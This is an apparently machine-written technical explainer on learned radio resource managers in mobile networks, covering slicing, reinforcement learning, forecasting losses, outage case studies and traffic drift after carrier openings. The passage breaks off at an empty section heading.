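# Reliability and failure modes of learned resource managers in live mobile networks

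## How learned models share out radio capacity

A mobile network's radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, radios and base-station computers that connect phones to the operator's core network. Every phone, sensor and vehicle in a cell shares the same limited radio capacity, so the base station must continually decide how much each one gets. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. A learned resource manager is a trained model that takes over some of this work. Its output either sets the allocation of radio resources or feeds directly into the calculation that sets it. The model's reliability depends on how closely the current traffic and network resemble its training data, and on what the operator can do once they no longer match.

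### What a base station has to share out

In radio engineering, a carrier is one frequency channel transmitted by one antenna sector, and the company that runs the network is called the operator. The base station divides each carrier into resource blocks, the smallest units of capacity it can assign to a user or service. A 10 MHz carrier has 50 resource blocks, each 180 kHz wide.

An operator can also reserve some of the blocks for one class of service. This reserved share is called a slice, and it has its own performance target, which the operator may have promised to a customer in a service-level agreement (SLA). *ColO-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned controller that divided a cell's 10 MHz carrier among three slices on an emulated network. The controller most often assigned 36 blocks to broadband, 3 to machine devices such as sensors, and 11 to low-delay traffic.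 Each slice served two users. A broadband user received 4 Mbit/s, a machine device 44.6 kbit/s and a low-delay user 89.3 kbit/s. Low-delay traffic therefore made up about 2% of the data but held 22% of the blocks. The extra blocks keep queues short, because a packet that arrives at an unpredictable moment is likely to find a free block straight away.

Besides allocating blocks, the base station also sets transmit power. Higher power reaches phones further away but causes more interference in neighbouring cells. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a controller that sets the power of each access point anywhere between 10 and 40 dBm (10 milliwatts to 10 watts).

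The base station also chooses a transmission rate for each user many times a second, which is called link adaptation. A faster transmission packs more data into each block and leaves less protection against errors, so it fails if radio conditions are worse than the base station assumed. Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, describe the usual rule. The base station starts from the phone's report of signal quality, which is often out of date. It raises its estimate slightly after every successful transmission and lowers it after every failure. The ratio between the two steps fixes the long-run failure rate. If engineers accept one failure in ten, the downward step has to be nine times the upward one, so that nine successes cancel one failure.

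Operators can also reconfigure the network itself. Tilting an antenna down concentrates its signal near the mast, and tilting it up extends the cell's reach. When traffic is low, such as at night, operators can switch off whole cells or part of an antenna array to save energy.

Fixed rules can make all of these choices, but engineers have to tune them by hand. Demirel and colleagues, at the equipment maker Ericsson, argue that hand-tuned rules frequently underperform because cells differ in site, antenna, radio technology and the phones people carry, and because traffic and radio conditions keep changing. Ericsson sells learned models, so it has an interest in this argument. A step size that suits a quiet suburb may make a rule adjust too slowly beside a motorway, whereas a model could in principle learn the right response to each from data. Lu and colleagues, at Michigan State University,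 make the milder claim that rules still work where conditions are well defined but become hard to design and maintain where conditions and objectives keep shifting. Operators have begun to use such models for commercial traffic. By June 2026, 15 operators had trialled or deployed Ericsson's package of models for base-station software, which includes one for link adaptation, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson embeds AI in its RAN*.

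### Timescales, and where the models run

Where a model can run depends largely on how quickly it must decide. The scheduler, which is part of the base-station software, assigns blocks to individual users in every slot, and a slot lasts a millisecond or less. Link adaptation runs at a similar rate. A round trip to an outside controller can take longer than a scheduling decision allows, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026). A model for either task therefore has to run inside the base station.

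Slower decisions can be made outside the base station. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that five operators formed in 2018, has specified a platform for them called the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). Programs on the RIC read measurements from base stations and send settings back, and they need not come from the base station's maker. The RIC's near-real-time tier runs control programs called xApps, in loops of between 10 milliseconds and one second. Its non-real-time tier runs programs called rApps, in loops longer than a second, and operators can train models there for use on the faster tier. Researchers have also proposed dApps, third-party programs that would run inside the base station in loops under 10 milliseconds, but the O-RAN specifications do not yet include them as a standard tier.

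| Choice | What changes | Typical interval | Usual place for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Which user gets which blocks | Milliseconds | Base-station software |
| Link adaptation | Transmission rate to one user | Milliseconds | Base-station software |
| Power control | Transmit power | Milliseconds to seconds | xApp |
| Handover | Which cell serves a moving phone | Milliseconds to seconds | xApp or base-station software |
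| Slice split | Blocks reserved for each slice | Tens of milliseconds to minutes | xApp |
| Energy saving | Cells or antennas switched off | Minutes to hours | rApp, often with an xApp |
| Coverage | Antenna tilt | Well over a second | rApp |
| Planning | Sites and frequencies | Up to months | rApp or offline planning tools |

The boundaries between timescales are loose. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) places slicing in the loop between 10 milliseconds and one second, while Lu and colleagues give a range of seconds to minutes for dividing resources and minutes to hours for resizing slices. Cell planning can be slower still, since a plan that calls for new masts takes months to carry out. *Artificial Intelligence in Open Radio Access Network* (2021) assigns cell planning and frequency reuse to the non-real-time tier and sets no upper limit on the length of that loop.

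One task can also span several tiers. In an energy-saving example from Chih-Lin I and colleagues, an rApp uses a trained model to work out how far a large antenna array can shrink without harming service, and passes that limit down as a policy. An xApp then uses current radio measurements to pick an array configuration within the limit, and the base station applies it. Energy and service measurements go back up the tiers, and the operator uses them to judge the savings and whether the model needs an update.

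RICs are less established than the base-station software they control. Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe them as already in use, with xApps and rApps running in operator labs and research testbeds. Results for xApps therefore come mostly from emulated or small experimental networks and may not carry over to live ones.

### Forecasters and policies

Learned managers come in two designs. In the first, the model predicts demand or radio conditions, and a separate rule acts on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 8 Mbit/s of broadband traffic in the example cell over the next few minutes, and each block can carry 0.25 Mbit/s in the present radio conditions. The rule divides the predicted traffic by the capacity of a block to get 32 blocks, adds a safety margin of one eighth and reserves 36. Engineers can widen the margin without changing the model, and a few minutes later they can compare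 the prediction with the traffic that arrived.

In the second design, the model is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It takes in measurements and outputs the split itself (36, 3, 11), which goes to the network without passing through a rule. The policy makes no forecast that engineers could compare with the traffic afterwards, so they have to judge it by the service that followed, which depends partly on the split.

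The two designs also need different training data. A forecaster needs examples labelled with the right answer, which in traffic forecasting can be measured once the period ends. Nobody can label the best split in the same way, because there are 1,326 ways to divide 50 blocks among three slices (counting those that leave a slice empty) and the network can use only one at a time. Lu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it learns from a score for what happened and doesn't need a label for the best possible action.

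Some systems split the decision between a learned model and a conventional scheduler. In xDiff, an xApp that Lu and colleagues describe, the model gives each pairing of user and block a preference between −1 and 1. The base station's scheduler then combines these preferences with its own priorities before assigning blocks.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step, a policy receives a state, the description of the network on which it bases its choice. For the example cell, the state consists of measurements such as the data rate to the phones, the amount of data waiting in the queue, and the number of transport blocks (the packages in which a base station sends data). These measurements reach the RIC sampled, aggregated and late, so the state never fully describes the cell's condition.

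The action is whatever the policy sets. In one of the xApps that Polese and colleagues built, the policy sets the number of blocks for each slice and the method the scheduler uses to share them among that slice's users. There are 1,326 ways to split the blocks and three methods available to each of the three slices, which gives 35,802 possible actions.

The reward is the number that scores the result. Polese and colleagues rewarded a higher data rate for broadband, more transport blocks for machine devices and a shorter queue for low-delay traffic. Bonati, Polese and colleagues (2022), in *OpenRAN Gym*, a toolbox built on the same software, combine goals of this kind in a weighted sum. For the example cell such a sum would look like this:

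r = w₁ × (broadband rate) + w₂ × (machine transport blocks) − w₃ × (low-delay queue)

The designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which set how much each slice's performance counts relative to the others'. Bonati and colleagues use queue length in the last term as a proxy for end-to-end delay because their base station has no direct measurement of that delay. A policy trained this way learns to shorten queues, which reduces users' delay only to the extent that queues caused it.

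The policy's aim is a high total over time, which Lu and colleagues write as the expected value of a discounted sum:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The sum includes later rewards because a split that looks good now may leave a queue that takes several steps to clear.

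Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers until its actions earn a high total reward. Polese and colleagues first trained theirs on more than 73 hours of recordings, and Bonati and colleagues note that the O-RAN specifications forbid deploying a model without such offline training. Inference uses the trained policy, with its internal numbers fixed, to turn the latest measurements into a split. Retraining repeats the training on newer data, for instance after a stadium opens next to the cell and changes its evening traffic. Forecasters go through the same three stages, but their training reduces prediction error instead of increasing reward.

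### One control cycle

In the example cell, the policy runs as an xApp, which subscribes to reports from the base station at a fixed interval. Bonati and colleagues let the user choose the interval; this example uses half a second. During each interval, the base station records data rates, queues and transport blocks for each slice, then sends them to the xApp. Measurements that a network routinely collects like this are called key performance indicators (KPIs). Suppose the KPIs show that the low-delay queue has grown since the last report.

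The xApp has to convert the figures to the model's input format. In Polese and colleagues' design, an encoder (a small neural network that compresses data) reduces the ten latest sets of three measurements to three numbers. The policy uses these to produce a new split, such as 33 blocks for broadband, 3 for machine devices and 14 for low-delay traffic. The xApp sends this split to the base station as a control message.

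The base station changes the reservations while it continues to serve its users. Its scheduler keeps assigning individual blocks within the new limits, and with one-millisecond slots it does so 500 times before the next report is due. The base station may also acknowledge the control message, but an acknowledgement is not evidence that service has improved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision-making in network control loops, treats the acknowledgement and the later change in measurements as separate milestones, and requires a check of the outcome before the service counts as verified.

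That check begins with the next report, which gives the length of the low-delay queue with 14 blocks allocated and the broadband rate with 33. During training, these figures determine the reward for the last action and form part of the state for the next one. New traffic also arrived during the half-second, so a shorter queue may be due to the three extra blocks or to low-delay users sending less. One cycle is not enough to tell which, and this is a large part of why training takes so many cycles.

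## When a wrong prediction becomes a service failure

When a learned resource manager runs a network, model errors and service failures can each occur without the other. A model error is a wrong output, such as a forecast of 16 Mbit/s when 22 Mbit/s arrives. A control failure is an allocation that performs worse than the baseline controller's would have. The baseline controller is the fixed, rule-based method that the model replaced. A service failure occurs when users lose service or the operator breaks an SLA.

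A policy makes no forecast, so it is wrong only if another action would have earned more reward, which is hard to establish afterwards. Control failures are similarly hard to observe, because engineers have to estimate what the baseline controller would have achieved by replaying recorded traffic through it or running it on similar cells. Service failures are easier to see, provided the operator measures the service.

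### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Each block carries 0.5 Mbit/s, and a model forecasts 16 Mbit/s for one slice. The rule adds the one-eighth safety margin from the earlier forecasting example and reserves 36 blocks, or 18 Mbit/s. The baseline controller would have reserved a fixed 40 blocks, or 20 Mbit/s. The SLA allows a delay of at most 0.1 seconds.

If traffic arrives at 22 Mbit/s and the slice can carry 18 Mbit/s, the queue grows by 4 Mbit every second. After ten seconds it holds 40 Mbit, and a packet that joins it waits about 2.2 seconds (40 ÷ 18). The slice breaks its SLA after only 0.45 seconds, so a controller that receives reports every half-second may detect the surge too late. The delay also outlasts the surge, because when traffic falls back to 16 Mbit/s, the slice has only 2 Mbit/s of spare capacity and needs 20 seconds to clear the queue.

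If only 10 Mbit/s arrives, 20 blocks are enough and 16 go unused. The forecast is wrong by 6 Mbit/s in both cases, but the slice's users notice only the shortage.

| What happens | Forecast error | Learned manager, 36 blocks | Baseline controller, 40 blocks | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s arrives | 6 too high | 16 blocks idle | 20 blocks idle | Model error |
| 19 Mbit/s arrives for one second | 3 too low | 0.06 s delay | No queue | Model error, control failure |
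| 22 Mbit/s arrives for ten seconds | 6 too low | 2.2 s delay | 1.0 s delay | All three |
| 16 Mbit/s arrives for half a second, but each block carries only 0.4 Mbit/s | None | 0.06 s delay | No queue | Control failure |

In the last case, the demand forecast is exactly right, but radio conditions have worsened. The 36 blocks now carry 14.4 Mbit/s, so the margin no longer covers the difference. A service failure can also happen independently of any prediction, for instance when a digger cuts the cable to the mast. During the ten-second surge, handing control back to the baseline controller would have roughly halved the delay but still broken the SLA.

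Idle blocks can also harm other slices. If the carrier has 50 blocks, reserving 36 for one slice leaves 14 for all the others, and one of those slices may be building up a queue while 16 of the reserved blocks sit unused. A calculation that covers one slice at a time omits this harm.

### Loss functions that price shortage above waste

Training adjusts a forecaster to reduce a loss function, the formula that scores its errors. The usual loss functions, average squared error and average absolute error, are symmetric, so a forecast that is 6 too high scores the same as one that is 6 too low. *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* (2023) argues that forecasters trained this way produce SLA violations and surplus capacity at nearly the same rate, although operators would much rather have the surplus. It proposes a loss with an adjustable parameter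 to control the rate of violations.

More recently, Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026), in *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks*, derived a loss directly from the operator's costs. (PRB stands for physical resource block.) If y is the demand and A is the allocation, the cost is:

C = c_u × max(0, y − A) + c_o × max(0, A − y)

Here c_u is the price of each unit of shortage and c_o the price of each unit of surplus. An extra unit of capacity saves c_u whenever demand exceeds the allocation and wastes c_o whenever it does not. Extra capacity is therefore worth adding until demand stays within the allocation with probability:

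τ = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

If shortage costs nine times as much as surplus, τ is 0.9, and the cheapest allocation is the 90th percentile of demand, the level that demand exceeds one time in ten. A forecaster can learn to predict this level by minimizing the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of an error by τ when the forecast is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. In the worked example, a forecast that is 6 too low has a loss of 5.4, and one that is 6 too high has a loss of 0.6.

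Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues tested the method on hourly 5G traffic from individual beams, the directional signals that each cover part of a cell. They trained models on 150 beams and tested them on 450 others in the following week. SARIMA, a classical statistical model, had a mean absolute error of 0.254 in normalised units and a cost of 0.117. A neural network that predicted a range of outcomes had a larger error in its middle forecast, 0.277, but a lower cost, 0.081, because its allocation followed the 90th percentile of that range.

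Their best model reduced the cost to 0.075. The reported saving of 43.6% is relative to another neural network, which had a cost of 0.133. Relative to SARIMA, the conventional method with the lower cost, the saving is about 36%. Most of it seems to come from allocating more than the central forecast, and little from the new loss. The conventional models allocated exactly their central forecast, with no safety margin. At the 90th percentile, the DeepAR network had a cost of 0.084 when trained with a standard loss and 0.082 when trained with the pinball loss. Adding a margin to SARIMA might therefore have achieved much of the same saving, but the researchers did not test this.

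The saving also depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which the researchers chose to represent an operator that puts service first. The best model's surplus was about three times SARIMA's (0.440 against 0.139), so an operator that cared more about energy could judge the models differently. The test used recorded traffic rather than a live network.

A fixed penalty per unit of shortage is a simplification, because a queue keeps growing for as long as the shortage lasts. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) describes an alternative loss that adds a fixed penalty for each SLA violation, equal to the cost of extra capacity for α times the service's peak demand. This suits a contract with a penalty for each breach, but it does little to train the model to keep an unavoidable breach small.

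*AWaRe-SAC* (2026) describes a system that decides which slices an operator should accept when bad weather may reduce capacity. The system uses a penalty to compare those decisions, whereas a forecaster uses its loss in training. If f is the fraction of the requested data rate that a slice receives, the penalty is the largest of several straight-line functions of 1 − f. It is zero when the slice receives its full requested rate, and it grows faster as f falls because steeper lines then apply. The designer can choose different lines for different services, since a video download tolerates a shortage that would ruin a phone call.

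### Failures that averages hide

Operators often judge a change by its effect on the network as a whole. Suppose 100 cells start at the same data rate, and a learned manager raises the rate by 5% in 95 of them and lowers it by 40% in the other 5. The network mean rises by 2.75%, although users in five cells now have much worse service. An operator that also looks at its worst cells would notice the loss.

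Averages over time have the same weakness. If the ten-second surge in the worked example occurs during an hour of otherwise steady 16 Mbit/s traffic, it raises the hourly average by less than 0.02 Mbit/s. A forecaster trained and tested on hourly data could therefore score well in an hour when the slice broke its SLA.

Failures are harder to detect when a cell is asleep. Suppose a model predicts low traffic for the evening and switches a cell off, but a crowd arrives. If the model fails to wake the cell, the neighbouring cells have to carry the traffic, and phones far from them get a weak signal or none. The sleeping cell records no dropped calls because it carries no calls, so its own KPIs don't show the failure.

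Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues assumed that a cell could sleep whenever its allocation fell to 10% of capacity or less. SARIMA allocated that little in 28.5% of hours, while their best model never did. The 28.5% includes all such hours, regardless of demand, so it does not measure how many wake-ups SARIMA would have missed.

An outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, shows how an operator can miss a serious failure, although the cause was a firewall upgrade and not a learned model. After the upgrade on 18 September 2025, ordinary calls still connected by another route, but calls to the emergency number failed, RNZ reported. The operator's measurements looked normal, and it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, its chief executive said in iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Emergency calls are such a small share of traffic that their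 failure barely changes a network-wide success rate. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reported that about 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, and linked the outage to several deaths.

### What public outage reports contain

Regulators publish some information about why networks fail. For the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, summarised 188 major incidents. System failures caused 60% of them, human errors 19%, natural events 13% and malicious acts 8%. Faulty software changes and updates cost users more time than any other technical cause, with over 500 million user hours out of a total of 1,743 million. (One user without service for one hour counts as one user hour.)

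Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began investigating two outages from the summer of 2025. BT attributed one to a software issue that cut calls between its EE network and other networks, including calls to emergency services. The other disrupted calls on Three's network across the country. Three's parent company blamed a spike in traffic after a third party changed a software configuration (ISPreview, 2025).

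The independent review of the Optus outage listed ten mistakes by engineers. One of them, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), was choosing an upgrade procedure that left out rerouting traffic. The Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call obligations.

Neither these accounts nor the US report on AT&T's February 2024 outage names a learned resource manager as a cause. This is weak evidence that learned managers are safe, because the accounts cover only large or serious failures and often describe the cause in broad terms. For example, a bad model release could appear in ENISA's figures as a faulty software change.

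Reporting thresholds exclude smaller failures. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires a mobile operator to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user minutes of phone service or an emergency call centre. If a bad allocation stopped 500 users in one cell from making calls for an hour, the loss would be 30,000 user minutes, a thirtieth of that threshold. The FCC also presumes that operators' filings are confidential, so even a reported failure may never become public. A policy that breaks SLAs while it learns on a live network could easily go unnoticed outside the company.

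### How one configuration error spread through AT&T's network

The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) attributes the outage to a misconfigured piece of equipment that an employee added to the live network at 2:42 a.m. during routine maintenance. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody had done so.

Equipment further along the network passed the error on because it lacked a control that would have contained it. An automatic protection mode then disconnected voice and 5G data processing from the radio towers, as designed, to stop the faulty traffic from spreading further. This turned a local error into a nationwide outage, and by 2:45 a.m. every device on the network had lost voice and 5G data service.

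AT&T took almost two hours to reverse the change. All the disconnected phones then tried to register with the network at once, which overloaded the registration system. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and full service took more than 12 hours to restore. The outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked over 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to emergency centres.

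AT&T's laboratory tests had not found the error. The FCC concluded that any tests meant to represent the live network had either failed to reproduce that network or had not covered the mistake's effect on the wider network. Tests of learned managers on emulated networks have the same limitation. A single rApp can also send a faulty policy to many cells unless the operator releases changes to a few cells first.

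AT&T's recovery took far longer than the reversal because the outage had created a new surge of demand. An operator that switches off a faulty learned manager may face a similar but shorter delay. In the worked example, once traffic has fallen back to 16 Mbit/s, the baseline controller, with its 40 blocks, still takes ten seconds to clear the 40 Mbit queue that built up under the learned manager.

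## How traffic and networks drift away from the training data

A learned resource manager can begin to fail because the traffic or the network has changed since engineers collected the training data. Engineers call this change drift. Unlike the AT&T outage, which began with an employee's mistake, failures caused by drift can begin without anyone making a mistake.

### Input drift and concept drift

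Let x be a model's input, such as the traffic on a carrier over the last three days, and y the quantity it predicts, such as the traffic in the next hour. P(x, y) is the probability that a given input and a given outcome occur together. It is the product of two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Input drift is a change in P(x), how often each input occurs. If a new housing estate fills up near a cell, busy evenings become more common, but they may still be followed by the same kind of night. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), how likely each outcome is for a given input. If a phone maker moves its automatic software downloads from 3 a.m. to 10 p.m., a quiet evening that used to be followed by a quiet night is now followed by a surge.

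Input drift does harm when it brings more inputs of kinds that were rare in the training data, but it can reduce the average error if easy inputs become more common. Concept drift is worse because even a model that learned the old relation perfectly will now be wrong. It is also harder to notice. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change in P(x) is detectable from the inputs alone, whereas detecting a change in P(y|x) typically requires the outcomes. For an hourly traffic forecast, the outcome arrives an hour later.

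Both factors can change at once. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system that works out a device's position from radio measurements. New positions bring new measurements, some of which resemble those from the old positions, so the position that a given measurement indicates changes too.

Papers use different names for the same kind of drift. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) calls input drift "covariate shift" or "feature drift", and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also lists "virtual drift" and "data drift". Cerqueira and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), so a paper that reports concept drift has not necessarily found a change in P(y|x). In an early network experiment, described in *A Model Drift Detection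 and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (2022), Manias, Chouman and Shami trained a model to predict the length of a phone's next packet from the previous ten. They then added emulated phones that requested larger images less often, and called the result concept drift. The added phones' packet patterns also differed from those in the training data, so the inputs had drifted as well.

### The counterpart for a policy

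For a policy, which makes no forecast, what matters is how the network responds to its actions. Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that state s′ follows when the policy takes action a in state s, and let R(s, a) be the reward. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents drift as a switch from one response to another at set times:

P(s′|s, a) = Pᵢ(s′|s, a) while Tᵢ₋₁ < t ≤ Tᵢ

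The reward function can switch in the same way. In the earlier example cell, the policy gives 11 blocks to low-delay traffic at a certain queue length. If a software update changes how the scheduler shares those blocks among the slice's users, the same 11 blocks may clear the same queue more slowly, which is a change in the network's response. If the operator instead signs a contract with a tighter delay limit and raises the reward's weight on the queue, the network responds as before, but the policy still allocates blocks according to the old balance between slices.

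In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of input drift is a change in how often each state occurs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a change in the reward or in the system's response to actions can alter it. A trained policy may still perform worse when state frequencies change, because it does not choose the right action in every state as the optimal policy does. If long queues were rare in training and are now common, poor decisions about them that once had little effect on overall performance may now reduce it substantially.

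### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Cerqueira and colleagues define the width of a drift as the time between its start and its end. Sudden drift has a width of zero. It can occur in a network, for example, when a new carrier opens at an existing site and takes over some of its neighbours' traffic.

In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. This happens as customers replace 4G phones with 5G ones over several years. Researchers sometimes use "incremental drift" for a single pattern that changes continuously, such as a steady rise in the data each customer uses.

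In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as when a ski resort's cells fill up every winter and empty every spring. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) would not count this as drift, because it defines drift as an unforeseeable change and treats a regular season as part of what the model should learn. A forecaster trained on several winters, with the date among its inputs, can predict the ski season, but one trained on three summer months has no examples of it.

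### How often Orange opens new carriers

The most detailed public evidence of how often an operator changes its network comes from Orange, France's incumbent operator. *A First Look at Operational RAN Updates* (Boiano, Chukhno and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes an Orange researcher, studied weekly configuration records for about 520,000 carriers from late 2020 to the end of 2024. About 65% of the carriers were 4G, 7% were 5G, and the rest were 2G or 3G. The team also had 15-minute traffic totals for every active carrier from October 2023 to December 2024.

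A new carrier typically spends about three weeks in development and two in testing before it opens to the public, and then usually stays open for years. Most of the recorded changes were steps in this process, and 5G accounted for 20% of all changes despite its small share of the carriers. Changes to the settings of an open carrier made up only 5.6% of the 4G changes and 1.1% of the 5G changes, and nearly all altered an antenna's compass direction.

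These small percentages probably understate how often settings change, because the team extracted antenna type, frequency and direction from the records but does not list antenna tilt or software settings. Those can also affect a model. In *RANPilot* (2026), most of a model's failures coincided with updates to radio control policies.

On average, a 4G carrier opened somewhere in France every 18 minutes and a 5G carrier every 54 minutes. These intervals come from weekly counts and assume that openings were evenly spaced within each week. The 4G rate amounts to about 29,000 openings a year, or roughly 9% of the 4G carriers in the records. Yearly 5G openings equal over a quarter of the 5G carriers. Carriers usually open in threes, one for each direction the site covers, so the number of separate site upgrades is much lower.

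The pace also varies between places. A new 4G carrier opened every 9.7 hours in Paris, every 2.5 days in Lyon and every three weeks in Nantes. In June 2024, just before the Paris Olympics, the Paris region gained a new 5G carrier every three hours. A forecaster for one cell may therefore go months without a nearby opening, while an rApp managing a large city has to handle new carriers every week.

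### What openings did to nearby traffic

About 86% of new carriers opened at sites that already had others. To measure the effect on these older carriers, Boiano and colleagues kept only openings that did not coincide with another change at the same site and in the same direction. This left 58% of the 4G openings and 44% of the 5G ones. For each older carrier at the site, they compared daily traffic in the 45 days after the opening with daily traffic in a 45-day period ending 15 days before it. They counted the carrier as affected if the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

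For 4G alone, more than 20,000 carriers were affected, which the team reports as 7.1% of the national network. The percentage appears to cover only 4G carriers, since 7.1% of all 520,000 carriers would be about 37,000.

The team then used a clustering algorithm to group the affected carriers by how their traffic had changed. It produced three clusters. The table gives the typical change in each, measured in standard deviations of the carrier's daily traffic before the opening.

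| Cluster | After a 4G opening | Share of affected carriers | After a 5G opening | Share of affected carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fall of 1.64 | 50% | Fall of 1.20 | 36% |
| B | Little lasting change | 38% | Little lasting change | 39% |
| C | Rise of 2.09 | 12% | Rise of 1.33 | 25% |

Engineers would expect cluster A, because the new carrier takes over part of the load. The team attributes the rises in cluster C to outside causes, such as growing local demand or the removal of nearby capacity.

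Boiano and colleagues call 7.1% a lower bound because they left out other kinds of network change, but the figure may overstate the effect of openings. The comparison spans more than three months, so a school holiday or the end of a tourist season could produce a difference by itself, and the team does not report how many carriers pass the same test at sites where nothing opened. More than a third of the affected carriers are in cluster B, where traffic hardly changed. If half of the 7.1% are in cluster A, traffic clearly fell after an opening on about 3.5% of 4G carriers.

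The weekly traffic pattern changed as well as the volume. For each affected carrier, the team compared the average weekly pattern in the month before the opening with the patterns in the previous month and the month after the opening. The pattern after the opening was less similar than the earlier one for 75.6% of carriers affected by a 4G opening and 70.7% of those affected by a 5G one. Some of this difference would arise without any opening, because the two earlier months were adjacent, while a two-week gap separated the month before the opening from the month after.

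Network-wide averages can hide drift as well as service failures. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that traffic may drift in only some cells while its overall distribution looks stable.

### Six forecasters before and after an opening

Boiano and colleagues next tested whether these changes harm forecasts. They took 1,800 carriers from cluster A and trained a separate model for each one on about three months of its traffic, ending four weeks before the update. Each model predicted the next hour's traffic from the previous 72 hours. They did this with five kinds of neural network (LSTM, Transformer, TCN, N-BEATS and TSMixer) and with DLinear, a much simpler linear model. They did not train any of the models further during the test.

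The team measured errors over a two-week control period, the week before the update, the week of the update and the week after it. It used two percentage measures. If y is the actual traffic in an hour, ŷ the forecast and n the number of hours, they are:

sMAPE = (200 ÷ n) × Σ |y − ŷ| ÷ (|y| + |ŷ|)

WAPE = 100 × Σ |y − ŷ| ÷ Σ |y|

WAPE divides the total error by the total traffic, so busy hours count for more. sMAPE averages the percentage errors for each hour, so a quiet hour at night counts as much as the evening peak. The maximum sMAPE is 200%. The table shows the published results averaged over the six designs.

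| Period | sMAPE, 4G opening | sMAPE, 5G opening | WAPE, 4G opening | WAPE, 5G opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 53% | 60% | 44% | 50% |
| Week before | 54% | 64% | 45% | 55% |
| Week of the update | 88% | 86% | 75% | 75% |
| Week after | 76% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Rise, week before to week after | 41% | 27% | 66% | 40% |

The rises are relative, so a 66% rise in WAPE means it went from about 45% to 75%. Every design got worse on both measures. DLinear had the smallest rises, and TSMixer had the largest after a 4G opening. Boiano and colleagues also single out the Transformer as badly affected, but after a 4G opening only DLinear's errors rose less.

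### How much of the rise is real

The carriers in this test were selected because their traffic had fallen, so the results describe how a forecaster performs after a fall. The average effect across all carriers near an opening is probably smaller. The selection also makes the cause less certain, because cluster A could include carriers whose traffic fell around the same date for some other reason.

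The fall in traffic raises percentage errors even if the absolute error stays the same. An error of 10 units is 10% of 100 units of traffic but 16.7% of 60. With no change in absolute error, a 40% fall in traffic would account for the whole 66% rise in WAPE after a 4G opening, and a 29% fall would account for the 40% rise after a 5G opening.

Boiano and colleagues report the falls in standard deviations, so their paper does not show whether traffic fell that far. Falls of 1.64 and 1.20 standard deviations would match those percentages if the standard deviation of a carrier's daily traffic were about 24% of its mean. That is plausible for a single carrier with busy weekdays and quiet weekends, so much of the rise could come from the smaller denominator. sMAPE also rises when traffic falls and the forecast error stays the same. If the forecast is 10 units too high, sMAPE is 9.5% when traffic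 is 100 units and 15.4% when traffic is 60.

The result is still informative. Hourly swings usually shrink when traffic does, so a forecaster that had adjusted to the lower level should have made smaller absolute errors. But the cost formula in the previous section is based on blocks rather than percentages, so an absolute error of the same size and direction costs the operator as much as it did before the opening.

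The direction of the error also matters, and the team does not report it. A model trained on the higher traffic will probably forecast too much traffic after a fall, which leaves blocks idle and keeps cells awake when they could sleep. Users are more at risk in cluster C, where traffic rose and a forecast based on the old level would be too low. The team did not test forecasts for those carriers.

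The forecasts were also poor before the update, with sMAPE above 50% for every design and a total error of nearly half the total traffic. Even then, the one-eighth safety margin in the earlier examples would often have been too small. The team did not compare the models with a simple rule, such as repeating the last hour's traffic, which would adjust to a new level within an hour. It is therefore unclear whether the models were worth using before or after the opening.

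The test may understate the effect because carriers can serve phones during their two weeks of testing, so some traffic may have moved before the official opening. For 5G openings, WAPE had already risen from 50% in the control period to 55% in the week before opening. The relative increase after opening is about 55% when measured from the control period, compared with 40% when measured from the week before.

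The error in the week of the update is harder to interpret because some of it may come from maintenance. For every design, sMAPE was higher that week than the week after. Engineers may have switched off existing carriers for part of the installation, and an hour with no traffic scores the maximum 200% however small the forecast. The team describes the decline as persistent, but followed the carriers for only one week after the update.

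### Which kind of drift is an opening?

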